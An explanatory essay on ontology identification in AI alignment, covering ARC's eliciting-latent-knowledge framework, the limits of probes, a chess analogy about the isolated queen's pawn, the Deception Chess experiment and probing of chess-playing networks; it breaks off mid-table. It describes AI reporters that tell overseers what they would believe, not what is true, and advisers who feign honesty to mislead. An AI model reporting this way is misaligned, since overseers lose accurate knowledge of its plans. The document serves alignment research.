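# Ontology identification: translating an AI system's concepts into terms its overseer understands

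## Background: concepts, world models and faithful translation

Ontology identification is the problem of finding how the concepts an AI system uses to represent the world correspond to those of its overseers. An ontology here is the set of concepts that a person or system uses to model the world. A chemist's ontology contains molecules and bonds, and a cook's contains dough, heat and doneness. Both can predict what will happen to a loaf in the oven. Two models have an ontology mismatch when they predict the same observations using different concepts.

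The problem arises for AI because nobody chooses the concepts of a modern machine-learning system. Training adjusts the system until its predictions are good, and it ends up with whatever internal concepts make them good. The people who must judge its plans still need answers in their own terms. If the translation is wrong, the answer to a plain question such as "is anyone hurt?" can be false even though the system's predictions depended on the true answer.

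De Blanc (2011) described the problem before it was called ontology identification. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems* considers an agent whose goal refers to things in its model of the environment. If the agent replaces that model, the goal may no longer have a definite meaning. The name comes from *Ontology identification problem*, a page Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote for Arbital, an online reference work. An accompanying tutorial, *ontology identification*, defines the problem as loading a goal into an agent whose representation of the world will probably change in ways its developers did not foresee. The standard exercise, from Yudkowsky's *Diamond maximizer* (2015), concerns an agent whose only goal is to make as much diamond as possible.

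The Alignment Research Center (ARC) later gave the term a narrower sense. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked how to get honest answers about a model's latent knowledge, meaning facts that its predictions depend on but that do not appear in its outputs. They used "ontology identification" only for the case in which the model predicts by probabilistic inference over concepts that correspond somehow to human ones, so that the main task is to work out the correspondence. They started from a trained predictor, whereas Arbital starts from an agent that revises its model of physics. Their goal was also more modest than Arbital's, since they wanted only correct answers to straightforward questions, such as whether someone has tampered with a camera, and set borderline cases aside. They did not know how much of the larger problem this covers, and their estimates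 of its share of the remaining difficulty ranged from 5% to 50%.

### Activations and probes

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each of which computes a list of numbers, called activations, from the list before it. Chameleon-7B, a model that handles both images and text, has 4,096 activations for a single token (a word, a piece of a word or a piece of an image) at a single layer, according to *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026). Anything a network represents about the world is in lists like this one, which have no labels.

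A probe is a small model that a researcher trains to predict a labelled concept from activations. Suppose the concept is truth. The researcher collects statements, labels each one true or false, runs them through the network and records the activations $h_1, \dots, h_d$ at one layer. A linear probe then computes a weighted sum:

$$\hat{y} = g(w_1 h_1 + w_2 h_2 + \dots + w_d h_d + b)$$

Here $g$ turns the sum into a prediction, such as a probability between 0 and 1, and fitting chooses the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ that make the predictions match the labels as closely as possible. High accuracy on new statements means the concept can be decoded from the activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on network internals, calls this a fairly coarse, correlational finding.

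Probing is correlational because a probe can decode a concept that the network doesn't use. Sometimes the probe has learnt the task itself instead of reading the concept from the network. For example, a probe for parts of speech can score well by memorising which words are nouns. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the usual guard against this, a control task in which each word gets a random label. A probe that does nearly as well on the random labels has memorised the words rather than learnt the concept.

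Networks also encode information that their task doesn't require. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) built an artificial task in which one property of the input was noise, irrelevant to the right answer. Probes still recovered that property from the trained network well above chance.

The information may also remain in a part of the network that no longer affects the output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision networks that count the objects in a picture. In the final layers, a probe could read the count accurately from the patches that contained objects, yet swapping the activations of those patches had little effect on the network's answer. In the middle layers, the swap did change the answer, although a probe could read the count only weakly. Probe results can therefore overstate or understate how much a network uses a concept, and a weak result is poor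 evidence that the concept is unused.

Testing whether a network uses a concept requires changing its activations and watching the output. Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, did this with an existing truth probe for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They broke the activations down into features, which are recurring patterns, and deleted some of them. Deleting features that both the probe and the model relied on flipped the model's output up to 27% of the time, compared with 6% for an equally large set that only the probe relied on and 1% for a random set. The gap suggests that a probe's weights don't simply pick out what the model relies on, though this is one probe on one model and the percentages may well differ elsewhere.

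*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) distinguishes a probe that works on inputs like its training data from one that still works, without retraining, on deliberately altered inputs. Success on altered inputs is stronger evidence, but the paper treats both results as weaker than showing that the model acts on the signal.

Probes have another limit for ontology identification, which greater accuracy would not remove. Their labels come from the overseer, the person or group that must judge the system's outputs and may know less than the system does. Researchers can therefore use a probe to look for the overseer's concepts in the network, but not to list the network's own concepts.

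### Two world models and a map between them

A world model is the internal representation that a person or system uses to explain and predict what it observes. Someone watching a camera feed of a diamond on a pedestal expects to see the diamond in the next frame because they model it as a solid object that stays where it is. If this person owns the diamond and an AI system proposes plans for guarding it, the owner is the overseer and has to approve or reject each plan based on what the camera would show.

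Paul Christiano, the first author of ARC's report, wrote this situation down formally in 2021. The human's world model is

$$W = (S, P, \Omega, O).$$

$S$ is the set of possible histories of the world, each describing in the human's terms which objects there are and how they move over time. $P$ assigns a probability to each history, which reflects the human's expectations about how things start out (cars are on roads, fish are in the sea) and how they behave. $\Omega$ is the set of possible observations, such as videos. $O$ is a function from $S$ to $\Omega$ that gives what the human would observe in each history. To answer a question about a video $\omega$, an ideal human works out which histories could have produced $\omega$, weights them by their probability and derives the answer from the weighted histories.

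The AI system has a model of the same form,

$$W' = (S', P', \Omega, O').$$

The observations $\Omega$ are common to both. The states are not: $S'$ may consist of histories of atoms, or of something with no human name. A translation is a map $c$ from $S'$ to $S$, which takes each state of affairs in the AI's terms to the human description of it. With $c$ in hand, the intended way to answer a question $q$ about a video $\omega$ is

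$$\text{Answer}\big(q,\; c(P'(s' \mid O'(s') = \omega))\big).$$

The system first infers what is going on in its own model, then $c$ maps the result into the human's model, where ordinary human semantics determines the answer. This translation is faithful because the answer depends on what the system represents, not on what the listener would expect to hear. ARC calls a component that answers this way a direct translator, and contrasts it with a human simulator, which answers what a person would believe after watching the same video.

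ARC gives a small example of $c$. The human model has one variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the vault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The AI's model instead has one variable for every position $(x, y, z)$ in space, whose value is whatever is at that position. The translation finds the position that contains the diamond and checks which of the human variable's values covers it.

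Since the system will usually be uncertain, the translation has to carry probabilities across as well. If there is only one diamond and $V$ is the set of positions inside the vault, then

$$\Pr(\text{inside the vault}) = \sum_{(x,y,z) \in V} \Pr(\text{diamond at } (x,y,z)).$$

Suppose that these terms add up to 0.03, and that nearly all the remaining probability is on positions inside a pack moving away down the road. The answer is then "inside a robber's pack", even if the predicted video shows a diamond on the pedestal throughout. The calculation doesn't use the video once the system has inferred what happened.

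The vault is a fixed box of coordinates, but a pack moves and changes shape, so even in this toy example the translation must find the pack among the contents of the positions before it can determine what is inside. The map $c$ also discards almost all the information in a state. A space of 1,000 positions, each holding one of three things, has $3^{1000}$ possible states, and $c$ maps them to a handful of answers. Two states get the same answer if they differ only by a centimetre in where the diamond lies, but an owner who only wants to know whether the diamond is safe doesn't need that detail.

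### Three kinds of mismatch

In the coordinate example, the AI's concepts are finer than the human's. Christiano and colleagues give more extreme examples, such as people who think in terms of rigid bodies and fluids while the AI represents only atoms, or people who use the standard model of physics while the AI represents vibrating strings. They find such mismatches useful for building examples but do not expect them to occur. If one did, they add, it would be among the easier cases, because scientists are good at working out how a new low-level theory implements an old one.

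An AI system's concepts can also be more abstract than its overseer's. ARC imagines a system that makes long-range forecasts from unfamiliar principles about how ideas spread through a society, without referring to what individual people believe or want. An overseer who asks what one person wants is asking about something the system didn't need to represent to make its forecast. The forecast still has implications for individuals, and a good system would correctly predict what each of them will say. This is part of the danger, because it is easy to substitute those predictions for a translation of the system's concepts.

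ARC worries most about a third kind of mismatch, in which the system's internal structure matches nothing that a person would call an abstraction. The structure might consist of rules of thumb for reasoning mixed with beliefs about particular things, or of a mass of correlations that captures real regularities but has no hierarchy. ARC's evidence was that researchers looking inside large language models in 2021 could recognise some structures but could make no sense of many others. This evidence is weak because, as ARC allows, a computation that nobody has explained may still turn out to use familiar concepts. The argument relies more on a warning against lack of imagination than on any worked example. Still, it puts the burden of proof on anyone who assumes that a system's concepts will be human ones at a finer or coarser level of detail.

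### Vocabulary, length and recognition

When ARC announced the report, it described the core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. A map can fail to help an overseer for largely unrelated reasons, which are worth distinguishing because a remedy for one may not help with the others.

The listener's vocabulary may be too small to express the concept. Suppose that the AI's model includes the bacteria in Alice's lungs and the human's model has only the word "sick". Then $c$ can report that Alice is sick, but it has to leave out the bacteria, and the course of her illness will look random to the human. Improving $c$ doesn't help, because the limitation is in $S$. Teaching might help by enlarging $S$, but how much it can do so depends on the learner and the concept.

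A map may exist and still be too long to use. Someone could list every state in $S'$ with the right human description beside it, but there are $3^{1000}$ states, so nobody could write or check the list. The coordinate rule is short only because a vault happens to be a simple region of space. ARC admits that it cannot say precisely why a map should exist. Its informal argument is that both models predict well because each corresponds to reality, so the AI's concepts can be translated into the human's through the reality they both describe. This is plausible, but it doesn't limit how long the map can be, and ARC regards the cases where the map is more complex than the AI's predictor as the hardest.

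Finally, even if a short and correct map exists, people may be unable to find it or tell it from a wrong one. The two models share $\Omega$, so anyone can test the system's prediction of a video by waiting for the video. $c$ can't be tested this way, because its outputs are claims about what lies behind the observations, and the overseer can check those claims only in situations the overseer already understands. Christiano and colleagues offer a hopeful comparison. If aliens handed us the program that simulates our universe, along with the code that renders it as video, the true correspondence might "click into place", and we might match the program's parts to ordinary objects within a few years, even if discovering its rules unaided would have taken tens of thousands.

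Rather than rely on that hope, they ask for a description of how people would recognise the right correspondence for any model they might be given. Their reason applies to studying networks by hand as much as to automatic methods. If a familiar concept is a very complicated function of a network's internals, a flexible enough translator can construct the concept from scratch and present it as something found in the network. A probe that memorises word labels does this on a small scale, and the random-label control detects it. ARC had no comparably powerful control for a translator that reports on matters its overseers cannot check.

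## Explaining pawn structure to a beginner

An expert and a beginner at a chessboard see the same pieces on the same squares, whereas the owner of the diamond sees only what the camera shows. In the formal model above, both players would have the same states $S$, and the map $c$ between them would be the identity. The expert's advantage is having concepts for describing those states that the beginner lacks. Chess therefore lets us study the problem of vocabulary separately from the problem of hidden facts.

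Suppose the beginner knows how each piece moves and captures, and how to count material. A queen usually counts for 9 points, a rook for 5, a bishop or knight for 3 and a pawn for 1. The board's columns, called files, are lettered a to h, and its rows are numbered from 1 on White's side to 8 on Black's. A pawn moves straight ahead along its file but captures one square diagonally forward. A White pawn on c3 therefore guards d4, meaning it can recapture if Black takes something there.

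### The isolated queen's pawn

In 1886 Johann Zukertort and Wilhelm Steinitz played a match for the world title. After eight moves of the ninth game, the pawns stood as follows, with capital letters for White and small letters for Black:

```
8  . . . . . . . .
7  p p . . . p p p
6  . . . . p . . .
5  . . . . . . . .
4  . . . P . . . .
3  . . . . . . . .
2  P P . . . P P P
1  . . . . . . . .
   a b c d e f g h
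```

Neither side had lost anything except two pawns, so the beginner would count 37 points each. An expert would also notice that White's pawn on d4 is an isolated queen's pawn. (The queen starts the game on the d-file, hence the name.) The term means that White has a pawn on the d-file and no pawn on either neighbouring file. Since pawns never stand on the first or last row, each file has six squares to check:

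$$\text{a White pawn on one of } d2,\dots,d7, \quad \text{and none on } c2,\dots,c7 \text{ or } e2,\dots,e7.$$

The beginner can apply this rule in a few seconds, using only words they already know. The second half requires looking at 12 squares. A computer can apply the rule just as easily, so it can be used to label positions for training a probe for the concept.

The rule replaces a very long list. Up to eight pawns of one colour can stand on the 48 available squares in

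$$\sum_{k=0}^{8} \binom{48}{k} = 465{,}174{,}935$$

ways, if we ignore whether a real game could reach them all. About 32 million of these arrangements satisfy the definition. Someone who read out one of them every second would need about a year to get through the list, and would then have to start again for Black. The list would also leave out the other pieces, and these largely determine whether the pawn is good or bad for its owner.

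### What the pawn does in a game

Because pawns capture diagonally forward, a White pawn could guard d4 only from c3 or e3, and could attack a Black piece on d5 only from c4 or e4. White has no pawn on any of these squares, and can put one on the c- or e-file only by capturing with a pawn from the b- or f-file. White must therefore guard d4 with pieces, while Black can put a knight on d5 without worrying that a pawn will drive it away. Steinitz had a knight there by move 11.

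The further consequences are harder to state. Exeter Chess Club's *Weak pawns*, a guide for club players, describes how one weak pawn leads to other weaknesses. A knight has to guard the pawn, so the player can't use the knight elsewhere and loses the initiative. The player then gives up ground and has to accept new weaknesses, until there are too many to defend.

The same pawn also has advantages. According to a book on the subject from the chess publisher New in Chess, a pawn on d4 supports a knight on e5, where the knight can join an attack on the king. The lack of pawns on the c- and e-files gives White's rooks room to move. The pawn may also advance to d5 and open the position before Black is ready. These advantages depend on having pieces to attack with, so they shrink as the players exchange pieces, while the pawn remains just as hard to defend. By one rule of thumb, the pawn is an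 asset when each side has a total of four bishops and knights, neutral with three and a liability with two or fewer.

Two games in the Exeter guide show that knowing the definition of an isolated pawn is little help in judging whether one is good or bad. Lasker, playing White against Reshevsky in 1936, had an isolated pawn on d4 and lost in 22 moves. Stoltz, playing White against Thomas in 1946, also had one on d4 and won in 32. Early in both games, each side had six pawns, and they stood on the same squares except that White's a-pawn was on a2 in one game and a3 in the other. The pieces differed. Reshevsky had a knight on d5 by move 13, which stopped the pawn from advancing, whereas Stoltz pushed his pawn to d5 on move 12 and won a bishop and a knight for a rook.

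In Zukertort's game, the difficulty continued even after the d-pawn was no longer isolated. On move 17 Steinitz took a knight on c3, and Zukertort recaptured with his b-pawn. White now had a pawn on the c-file beside the d-pawn, guarding it. But the pawn on c3 also needed guarding, and New in Chess treats the two as a single weakness, an "isolated pawn pair". According to the book, Zukertort was still roughly equal three moves later, until he exchanged a bishop for the knight on d5. This left each side with only one bishop or knight.

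On move 27 Steinitz attacked the rook that was guarding the pawn on d4. The rook had to move and still guard the pawn, so it left White's first row. Seven moves later a Black rook gave check on that row, and White soon resigned. An expert would trace the check back to the pawn on d4, but a beginner would have little reason to connect the two.

Experts have also disagreed about what the isolated queen's pawn is worth. Reuben Fine wrote, "Doubled, isolated and blockaded pawns are weak: avoid them!" Siegbert Tarrasch thought that the player with the isolated queen's pawn has "a clear advantage". The Exeter guide points out that Fine was writing about endgames and Tarrasch about the middlegame, which removes part of the disagreement. In the mid-twentieth century, most players accepted such a pawn only if they were ahead in bringing out their pieces. Then Spassky deliberately took one on with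 Black in five games of the 1969 world championship match, winning one and drawing four. More players began to follow him. A faithful account of what the concept means to an expert would have to include this disagreement about its value.

### Three ways to translate it

A teacher can translate the concept by giving its definition. The beginner can then recognise an isolated queen's pawn in any position, including ones that neither teacher nor pupil has seen. With a little help, the beginner can also work out why White has to guard it with pieces. But they can't judge from the definition whether the pawn is good to have or decide what to do about it, and the definition applies equally to Lasker's position and to Stoltz's.

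Another way is to list concrete variations, which are sequences of moves and replies. Every step is in the beginner's vocabulary, and the beginner can play the variation out on a board and count the material at the end, so it is much easier to check than a general claim. But a variation has to stop somewhere, and counting the pieces may not explain why the final position is good or bad. At move 24 of Zukertort's game, for example, White could have moved a rook to h3 to attack. Black's queen then takes the pawn on d4, White's queen takes a pawn on h7 with check, and Black's king moves to f8. Each side has won a pawn, so the beginner sees no change in the balance of material. New in Chess calls the attack "not dangerous for Black", but that is an expert's assessment of the final position and isn't part of the variation.

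Longer variations would help, but there are soon too many to write down. Zukertort resigned 30 moves after the position in the diagram. If each player had just three reasonable options at every turn, there would be $3^{60}$ lines of that length, or about $4 \times 10^{28}$. A small change in the position can also make a line useless. A teacher can instead choose a few examples and hope that the pupil forms the concept from them, but the teacher is then still teaching the concept rather than replacing it with variations.

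The third option is to use the nearest idea the beginner already has and say that White is "about a pawn behind". Chess programs do something similar when they report evaluations in units of a pawn. *Cheating Detection and Cognitive Modeling at Chess* explains that an evaluation of +1.50 means the player to move is "figuratively" a pawn and a half ahead. Such a number is short and lets the beginner compare positions. In an endgame where the isolated pawn is a burden, "about a pawn behind" may help the beginner choose correctly between two plans.

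But the beginner can count six pawns on each side, and may reasonably conclude that the adviser is mistaken or lying. They also can't tell from the number which pawn is weak, or that a knight on d5 would make matters worse. And the phrase is wrong in many positions. It would have misled anyone at move 8 of Zukertort's game, when all the bishops and knights were still on the board, and would have been badly wrong for Stoltz.

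A good teacher would give the definition, a few variations, and a rough idea of what the pawn is worth. The pupil would then know much more, but would still have to learn how to weigh the advantages and drawbacks in a new position, and nobody has a short rule for this.

### A true answer to "who is ahead?"

Suppose the beginner asks an expert who is ahead, meaning who has more material. After eight moves of Zukertort's game, the true answer is "neither". Except partway through an exchange, that remains true until move 38, when White loses a rook for a bishop and resigns. An honest adviser could therefore have given the same reassuring answer for nearly the whole game while White's position got worse.

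If the expert were an AI system and the game were a plan that an overseer had to approve, ARC's direct translator would answer "neither", because that is the correct answer to the question as the overseer means it. A human simulator would also answer "neither", because a person who counted the pieces would believe it. No test using this question could distinguish the two, and making the system more honest would not change the answer. The system would fully meet ARC's narrower aim of answering unambiguous questions correctly, but the overseer would still not know about the weakness.

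The beginner could ask better questions without learning any new words, such as "Which of my pieces can't I move without losing a pawn?" or "Would I still be all right if we exchanged all the bishops and knights?" Both draw out part of what the expert knows about the isolated pawn, and the beginner can check some of the answers by moving pieces around. But a beginner who has never heard of weak pawns lacks the concept that lets the expert see which questions matter, and so has no particular reason to ask these.

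A beginner might try to avoid this difficulty by asking only about the result, such as "who will probably win?". They would understand the answer, and it would take the weakness into account, but they couldn't check it before the end of the game. This might be acceptable in chess, where both players agree on what counts as winning and can test an adviser over many games. It is less acceptable when an overseer has to approve a plan only once, or when part of what they care about doesn't show up in any final score.

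The beginner could also ask the system what else about the position would affect the decision. This is probably the most useful of these questions, but to answer it the system has to mention the isolated pawn, and so has to choose among the same imperfect translations.

### What experts see, and what they can explain

The best-known evidence that chess experts organise a position differently comes from *Perception in Chess* (Chase and Simon, 1973). Chase and Simon tested one master, one Class A player (a strong amateur) and one beginner. Each player looked at a position for five seconds, then rebuilt it from memory on an empty board. For positions from the middle of real games, which had 24 to 26 pieces, the master put about 16 pieces on the right squares at the first attempt, the Class A player about 8 and the beginner about 4.

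Chase and Simon then scattered the pieces of some positions at random. On these boards, memory was unrelated to playing strength, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions. The master's advantage therefore came mainly from familiarity with the kinds of arrangement that occur in games rather than from a better memory in general. However, the Psychonomic Society's *Chunks amidst the ruins of Giuoco Pianissimo* describes a 1996 analysis in which Gobet and Simon pooled many such experiments and found that experts keep a slight advantage even on random boards.

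The experiment also suggests what the master was seeing. The players tended to put down several pieces in quick succession and then pause. Chase and Simon treated a pause of more than two seconds as the boundary between one remembered group, or chunk, and the next. To check this, they had the players copy positions that remained in view, and found that pieces placed after a single glance were related in much the same ways as pieces recalled without a pause. Of the master's 77 chunks in 14 positions, 47 contained a pawn chain. Pawn structure is evidently a large part of how this master took in a board, although the pawns in a chain guard one another, which makes a chain almost the opposite of an isolated pawn.

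When the players copied a position that remained in view, the master and the beginner linked pieces in very similar ways, such as by whether one guarded another or stood next to it. The correlation between their patterns was 0.95. In the memory task, though, the master's first chunk in middle-game positions averaged 3.8 pieces and the beginner's averaged 2.4. The master seems to have built larger units out of relations that the beginner could also see. If so, many of the master's units should be definable in the beginner's terms, as the isolated pawn is. However, Chase and Simon also found signs of more abstract groupings, such as pieces converging on the enemy king, which their list of simple relations didn't capture. And with only one player at each level, some of the differences may be between the individuals rather than between skill levels.

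An expert who can see a pattern may not be able to explain it. Adriaan de Groot, whose earlier work Chase and Simon were following up, found that masters considered better moves than weaker players did, but not more of them. A National Academies Press volume quotes his suggestion that experts come to perceive directly what they once had to infer. Someone who no longer goes through the steps of an inference may struggle to list them. Another National Academies Press volume, discussing how experts coach novices, notes that experts may be unable to describe their own thought processes or the reasons behind them.

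Hinds, Patterson and Pfeffer (2001), in *Bothered by abstraction*, compared the instructions that experts and beginners gave to novices for wiring an electronic circuit. The experts made more abstract and advanced statements and fewer concrete ones. In a second study, they measured how well the novices performed. Novices taught by beginners did better on the wiring task and reported fewer problems with the instructions, but those taught by experts did better on a different task in the same domain.

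The result fits the trade-off between variations and concepts in chess. Concrete steps are easier to follow in the case they were written for, while an abstract explanation is harder to use at first but carries over better to new cases. An overseer choosing between an AI system's explanations could therefore make the mistake of testing each one only on the case at hand and preferring the one that feels clearer. That would favour the concrete explanation, even if the abstract one would have prepared the overseer better for the next plan. However, Hinds and colleagues studied people who had to do a job themselves, not people who had to judge someone else's advice, and the experts in their study were trying to help.

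### Advice from stronger players

*Deception Chess* (Zane, 2023) reports an informal experiment in which a weaker player, Alex, played against a chess program with three stronger players as advisers. One adviser was honest and the other two secretly wanted Alex to lose, but Alex didn't know which was which. On the US Chess Federation scale, Alex's strength was very roughly 800 to 900 and the advisers' 1500 to 1600, while the program's was estimated at 1200 to 1300. The game took place in one sitting with a three-hour limit, and Alex and the advisers talked in a shared chat.

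Alex won. He chose his moves by comparing the advisers' suggestions rather than by trying to work out who was lying, and he found it much easier to judge a move than to come up with one. But he was wrong about the advisers, and at the end he gave one of the dishonest ones a 70% chance of being honest. That adviser had mostly suggested good moves to build trust, expecting the game to last long enough to betray that trust.

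On move 21 of the game, Zane, the honest adviser, recommended a bold queen move. A dishonest adviser made up a warning that the queen might get trapped, and Alex played a quieter move. Analysis with a chess program later showed that the danger was real and that the quieter move was the best available. The advisers were apparently not strong enough players to know when their own claims were true.

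On move 30 Zane suggested a sacrifice that he believed would lead to an easily won ending. The others were understandably suspicious, since they could see the material they would lose but had to rely on an expert's judgement for the benefit, and Alex played something else. Afterwards Zane wondered whether he should have held back moves that looked suspicious, even when he thought they were right. An adviser who chooses advice by whether the listener will accept it has begun to tell people what they expect to hear, rather than faithfully translating what he thinks.

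Zane organised only one more game. The player, who was new to chess and unsure of the notation, lost. The advisers, rated about 1900 on a chess website, were much further ahead. They could rarely discuss more than a move or two of any variation, so they gave general strategic advice instead, and the honest adviser found it hard to show why his ideas were better than the others'. One would expect this if advice about the role of a piece or pawn is harder to check than a concrete sequence of moves.

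The decisive mistake, however, was a bad trade that had little to do with strategy. With time running out, the newcomer followed a dishonest adviser and took a rook, although the honest adviser insisted that this was a terrible blunder, and the opponent then took the newcomer's queen. A beginner can understand losing a queen for a rook, and would have seen it by following the variation one move further. The two games differed in the gap in skill, the player's familiarity with the rules and the people involved, so their results can't show which difference mattered most. But it's hard to blame everything on missing concepts, since the newcomer knew all the concepts needed to avoid the losing move.

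## Finding human chess concepts inside chess-playing networks

AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned chess without the books, teachers and human games that give experts much of their knowledge. Its network began with random settings and improved by playing against itself until the program was stronger than any human player. If the network contains something like the concept of an isolated pawn or an unsafe king, it can't have copied the idea from people.

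In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues looked for human chess concepts by training probes on AlphaZero's activations. AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search procedure. The network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of how the game will end, and the search uses these outputs to explore possible continuations. McGrath and colleagues probed only the network. It has 20 blocks of layers, and each block outputs 16,384 activations, 256 for each square.

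### Turning chess knowledge into labels

The researchers used a computer to label positions because nobody could label enough by hand. They defined a concept as any function that takes a position and returns a number. They took 93 functions from Stockfish 8, an older chess program whose programmers wrote its evaluation rules themselves. Stockfish scores features such as material, mobility, king safety, threats and pawn structure, and combines the scores into a total. The researchers wrote another 116 functions, including a test for an isolated queen's pawn.

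They then applied these functions to positions from a database of human games, with up to 100,000 positions for training each probe and 30,000 for testing it. For a concept with a numerical value $c_n$ in position $n$, and activations $z_n$ at one block, training chose the weights $w$ and constant $b$ that minimise

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(w \cdot z_n + b - c_n\big)^2 + \lambda\Big(\sum_i |w_i| + |b|\Big).$$

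The first term is the average squared error. The second is a penalty that pushes most of the weights to zero, which makes the probe "sparse". Without the penalty, a probe with 16,384 weights might fit patterns that hold only in its training data.

McGrath and colleagues scored numerical concepts by

$$r^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_m (c_m - \hat{c}_m)^2}{\sum_m (c_m - \bar{c})^2},$$

where $\hat{c}_m$ is the probe's prediction for test position $m$ and $\bar{c}$ is the average value of the concept. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0. For yes-or-no concepts, they used equal numbers of positive and negative examples and a score of $2a - 1$, where $a$ is the share of correct answers. Guessing therefore scores 0 here too.

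They repeated this for every block and at many stages of training. For comparison, they trained probes on the raw input, on the activations of an untrained network, and on random labels.

The isolated queen's pawn shows why the comparison with the raw input matters. AlphaZero's input marks the squares that hold White pawns. When White is to move, a linear probe could give each of the six possible squares on the d-file a weight of 1 and each of the 12 on the c- and e-files a weight of −6. The sum of the weights of the squares with White pawns is positive exactly when White has an isolated queen's pawn. Since a linear probe could find this concept in the raw input, a high score later in the network would reveal little about what AlphaZero had learned.

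Counting isolated pawns is harder. A lone White pawn on a2 counts as one isolated pawn, and so does a lone pawn on b2, but the two together count as none. No weighted sum can produce these answers and also give 0 for a board without pawns. If a probe recovers the count much better from a trained network than from the input or an untrained network, then the network has learned to do part of the calculation.

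### What the probes recovered

The probes recovered many concepts well. Once AlphaZero had trained for 64,000 of its million steps, probes on the network's activations after ten blocks predicted Stockfish's total score with an $r^2$ above 0.75. Probes also accurately predicted whether a player could capture the opponent's queen and whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move. The checkmate result suggests that the network represents at least some consequences of moves not yet played. A second training run gave very similar results.

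Many scores started to rise at around 32,000 steps. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the paper's authors, noticed a change at about the same point when he compared games between different versions of AlphaZero. Before seeing the probe results, he judged that the version at 16,000 steps had only a crude grasp of what the pieces were worth, while the version at 32,000 steps had a solid one.

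In a separate test, the researchers tried to predict AlphaZero's evaluation from the difference between the two players' counts of each piece type. After 128,000 training steps, the best-fitting weights were close to the piece values beginners learn. This links at least one human concept to the network's output, though only by correlation.

In the journal version of *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) report that the scores typically climbed over the first blocks and levelled off after about the tenth. They infer that the later blocks either select moves or compute features outside their list of concepts. But the score for the checkmate threat rose throughout the network, and *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) notes that the bishop pair was clearest in the middle to late layers.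 The scores for Stockfish's measures of threats and imbalance (which compares the two sides' combinations of pieces) peaked early and then fell sharply.

A disproportionate share of the concepts that the probes recovered badly were about pawns. One example is the number of a player's pawns on the same colour of square as their only bishop. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the penalty on weights may be responsible, since there are usually more pawns on the board than any other kind of piece. The rule for the isolated queen's pawn supports this, because it is simple but needs 18 non-zero weights. AlphaZero may also have little use for some of these concepts, and we can't tell from a low score which explanation applies. An overseer relying on sparse probes would therefore have most trouble with pawn structure, which is also where our beginner most needed help.

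### When the probe and the label disagree

McGrath and colleagues also examined the 0.05% of test positions, about 15, where the probe's prediction of Stockfish's total score was furthest from the actual score. In 12 of them the prediction was more favourable to White than Stockfish's score, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen.

Suppose each side has 37 points of material, and Black's queen then takes White's queen. White can recapture on the next move, but a count made before then puts White nine points behind, 28 to 37. After the recapture, both sides have 28. As in Zukertort's game, the count is correct but a poor guide to who is winning.

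Stockfish's search continues through an exchange before relying on the evaluation function, so the function doesn't need to allow for a capture that is about to happen. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, and its network then has to estimate the result before the search has reached the recapture. McGrath and colleagues think this difference is why the network represents the coming capture and Stockfish's label leaves it out.

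Whether the probe or the Stockfish label is wrong depends on what the overseer wants to know. The probe is wrong if the overseer wants the number Stockfish's evaluation function gives, but if the overseer wants to know who stands better, the label is wrong and the probe is probably closer to the truth. The researchers wanted to find a human concept and used Stockfish's function to stand in for it, which works reasonably well in quiet positions but not halfway through an exchange.

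The probe was trained to reproduce the labels, so it gave a better answer than the labels only because of how it happened to generalise. In most training positions, Stockfish's score and the likely result of the next exchange would have agreed, so a probe could do well by using activations that track either. ARC worries about the same ambiguity in training reporters, but fears that a reporter will generalise to what people believe rather than to what is true.

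The researchers could tell because they could see the queen on the boards. An overseer who couldn't judge the positions would know only that the probe and the label differed a lot, and might try to fix the probe by training it harder on bad labels. A better remedy would be to score each position after the pending captures and train a new probe on those scores. If the 12 errors then disappeared, that would support the explanation.

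The evidence for it is suggestive but limited. The 12 positions are a tiny part of the test set, and a linear probe might have just learned to add a bonus whenever White attacks the queen. However, this was the first combination of concept, block and training stage that the researchers tried, so they didn't search for a striking example.

### Six concepts and a shuffled back row

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, reached a less encouraging conclusion about another network, a transformer (the type of network used in most language models) with 270 million parameters. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. They took positions from 10 million human games, had Stockfish 16 estimate the chance of winning after each legal move, and trained the network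 to predict these estimates. It plays fast online games at grandmaster level without search. Because its training positions came from human games, finding human concepts in it would be less surprising than finding them in AlphaZero.

Lomasov and colleagues probed the network for six concepts. For standard chess, they used positions from the Strategic Test Suite, 1,500 positions that experts have labelled by theme. To test whether the network had memorised familiar arrangements, they also used Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on each player's back row before the game. Experts annotated 240 Chess960 positions, 40 for each concept.

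The network receives a position as a sequence of tokens, followed by a token for the move to be evaluated. Two of the probes used only the move token's activations. One was a linear classifier (logistic regression), and the other was a concept vector, a direction in activation space along which positions with the concept should score higher than positions without it. The table below gives their accuracy in per cent after training on standard positions.

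| Concept | Concept vector, standard | Concept vector, Chess960 | Logistic regression, standard | Logistic regression, Chess960 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advancing the a-, b- or c-pawns | 83.3 | 76.5 | 77.0 | 72.5 |
| Advancing the f-, g- or h-pawns | 84.6 | 75.8 | 77.2 | 70.4 |
| Centre control | 77.2 | 72.9 | 70.6 | 69.2 |
| Knight outposts | 83.6 | 72.4 | 79.6 | 67.9 |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3 | 71.3 | 72.9 | 63.3 |
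| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7 | 74.6 | 81.8 | 72.6 |

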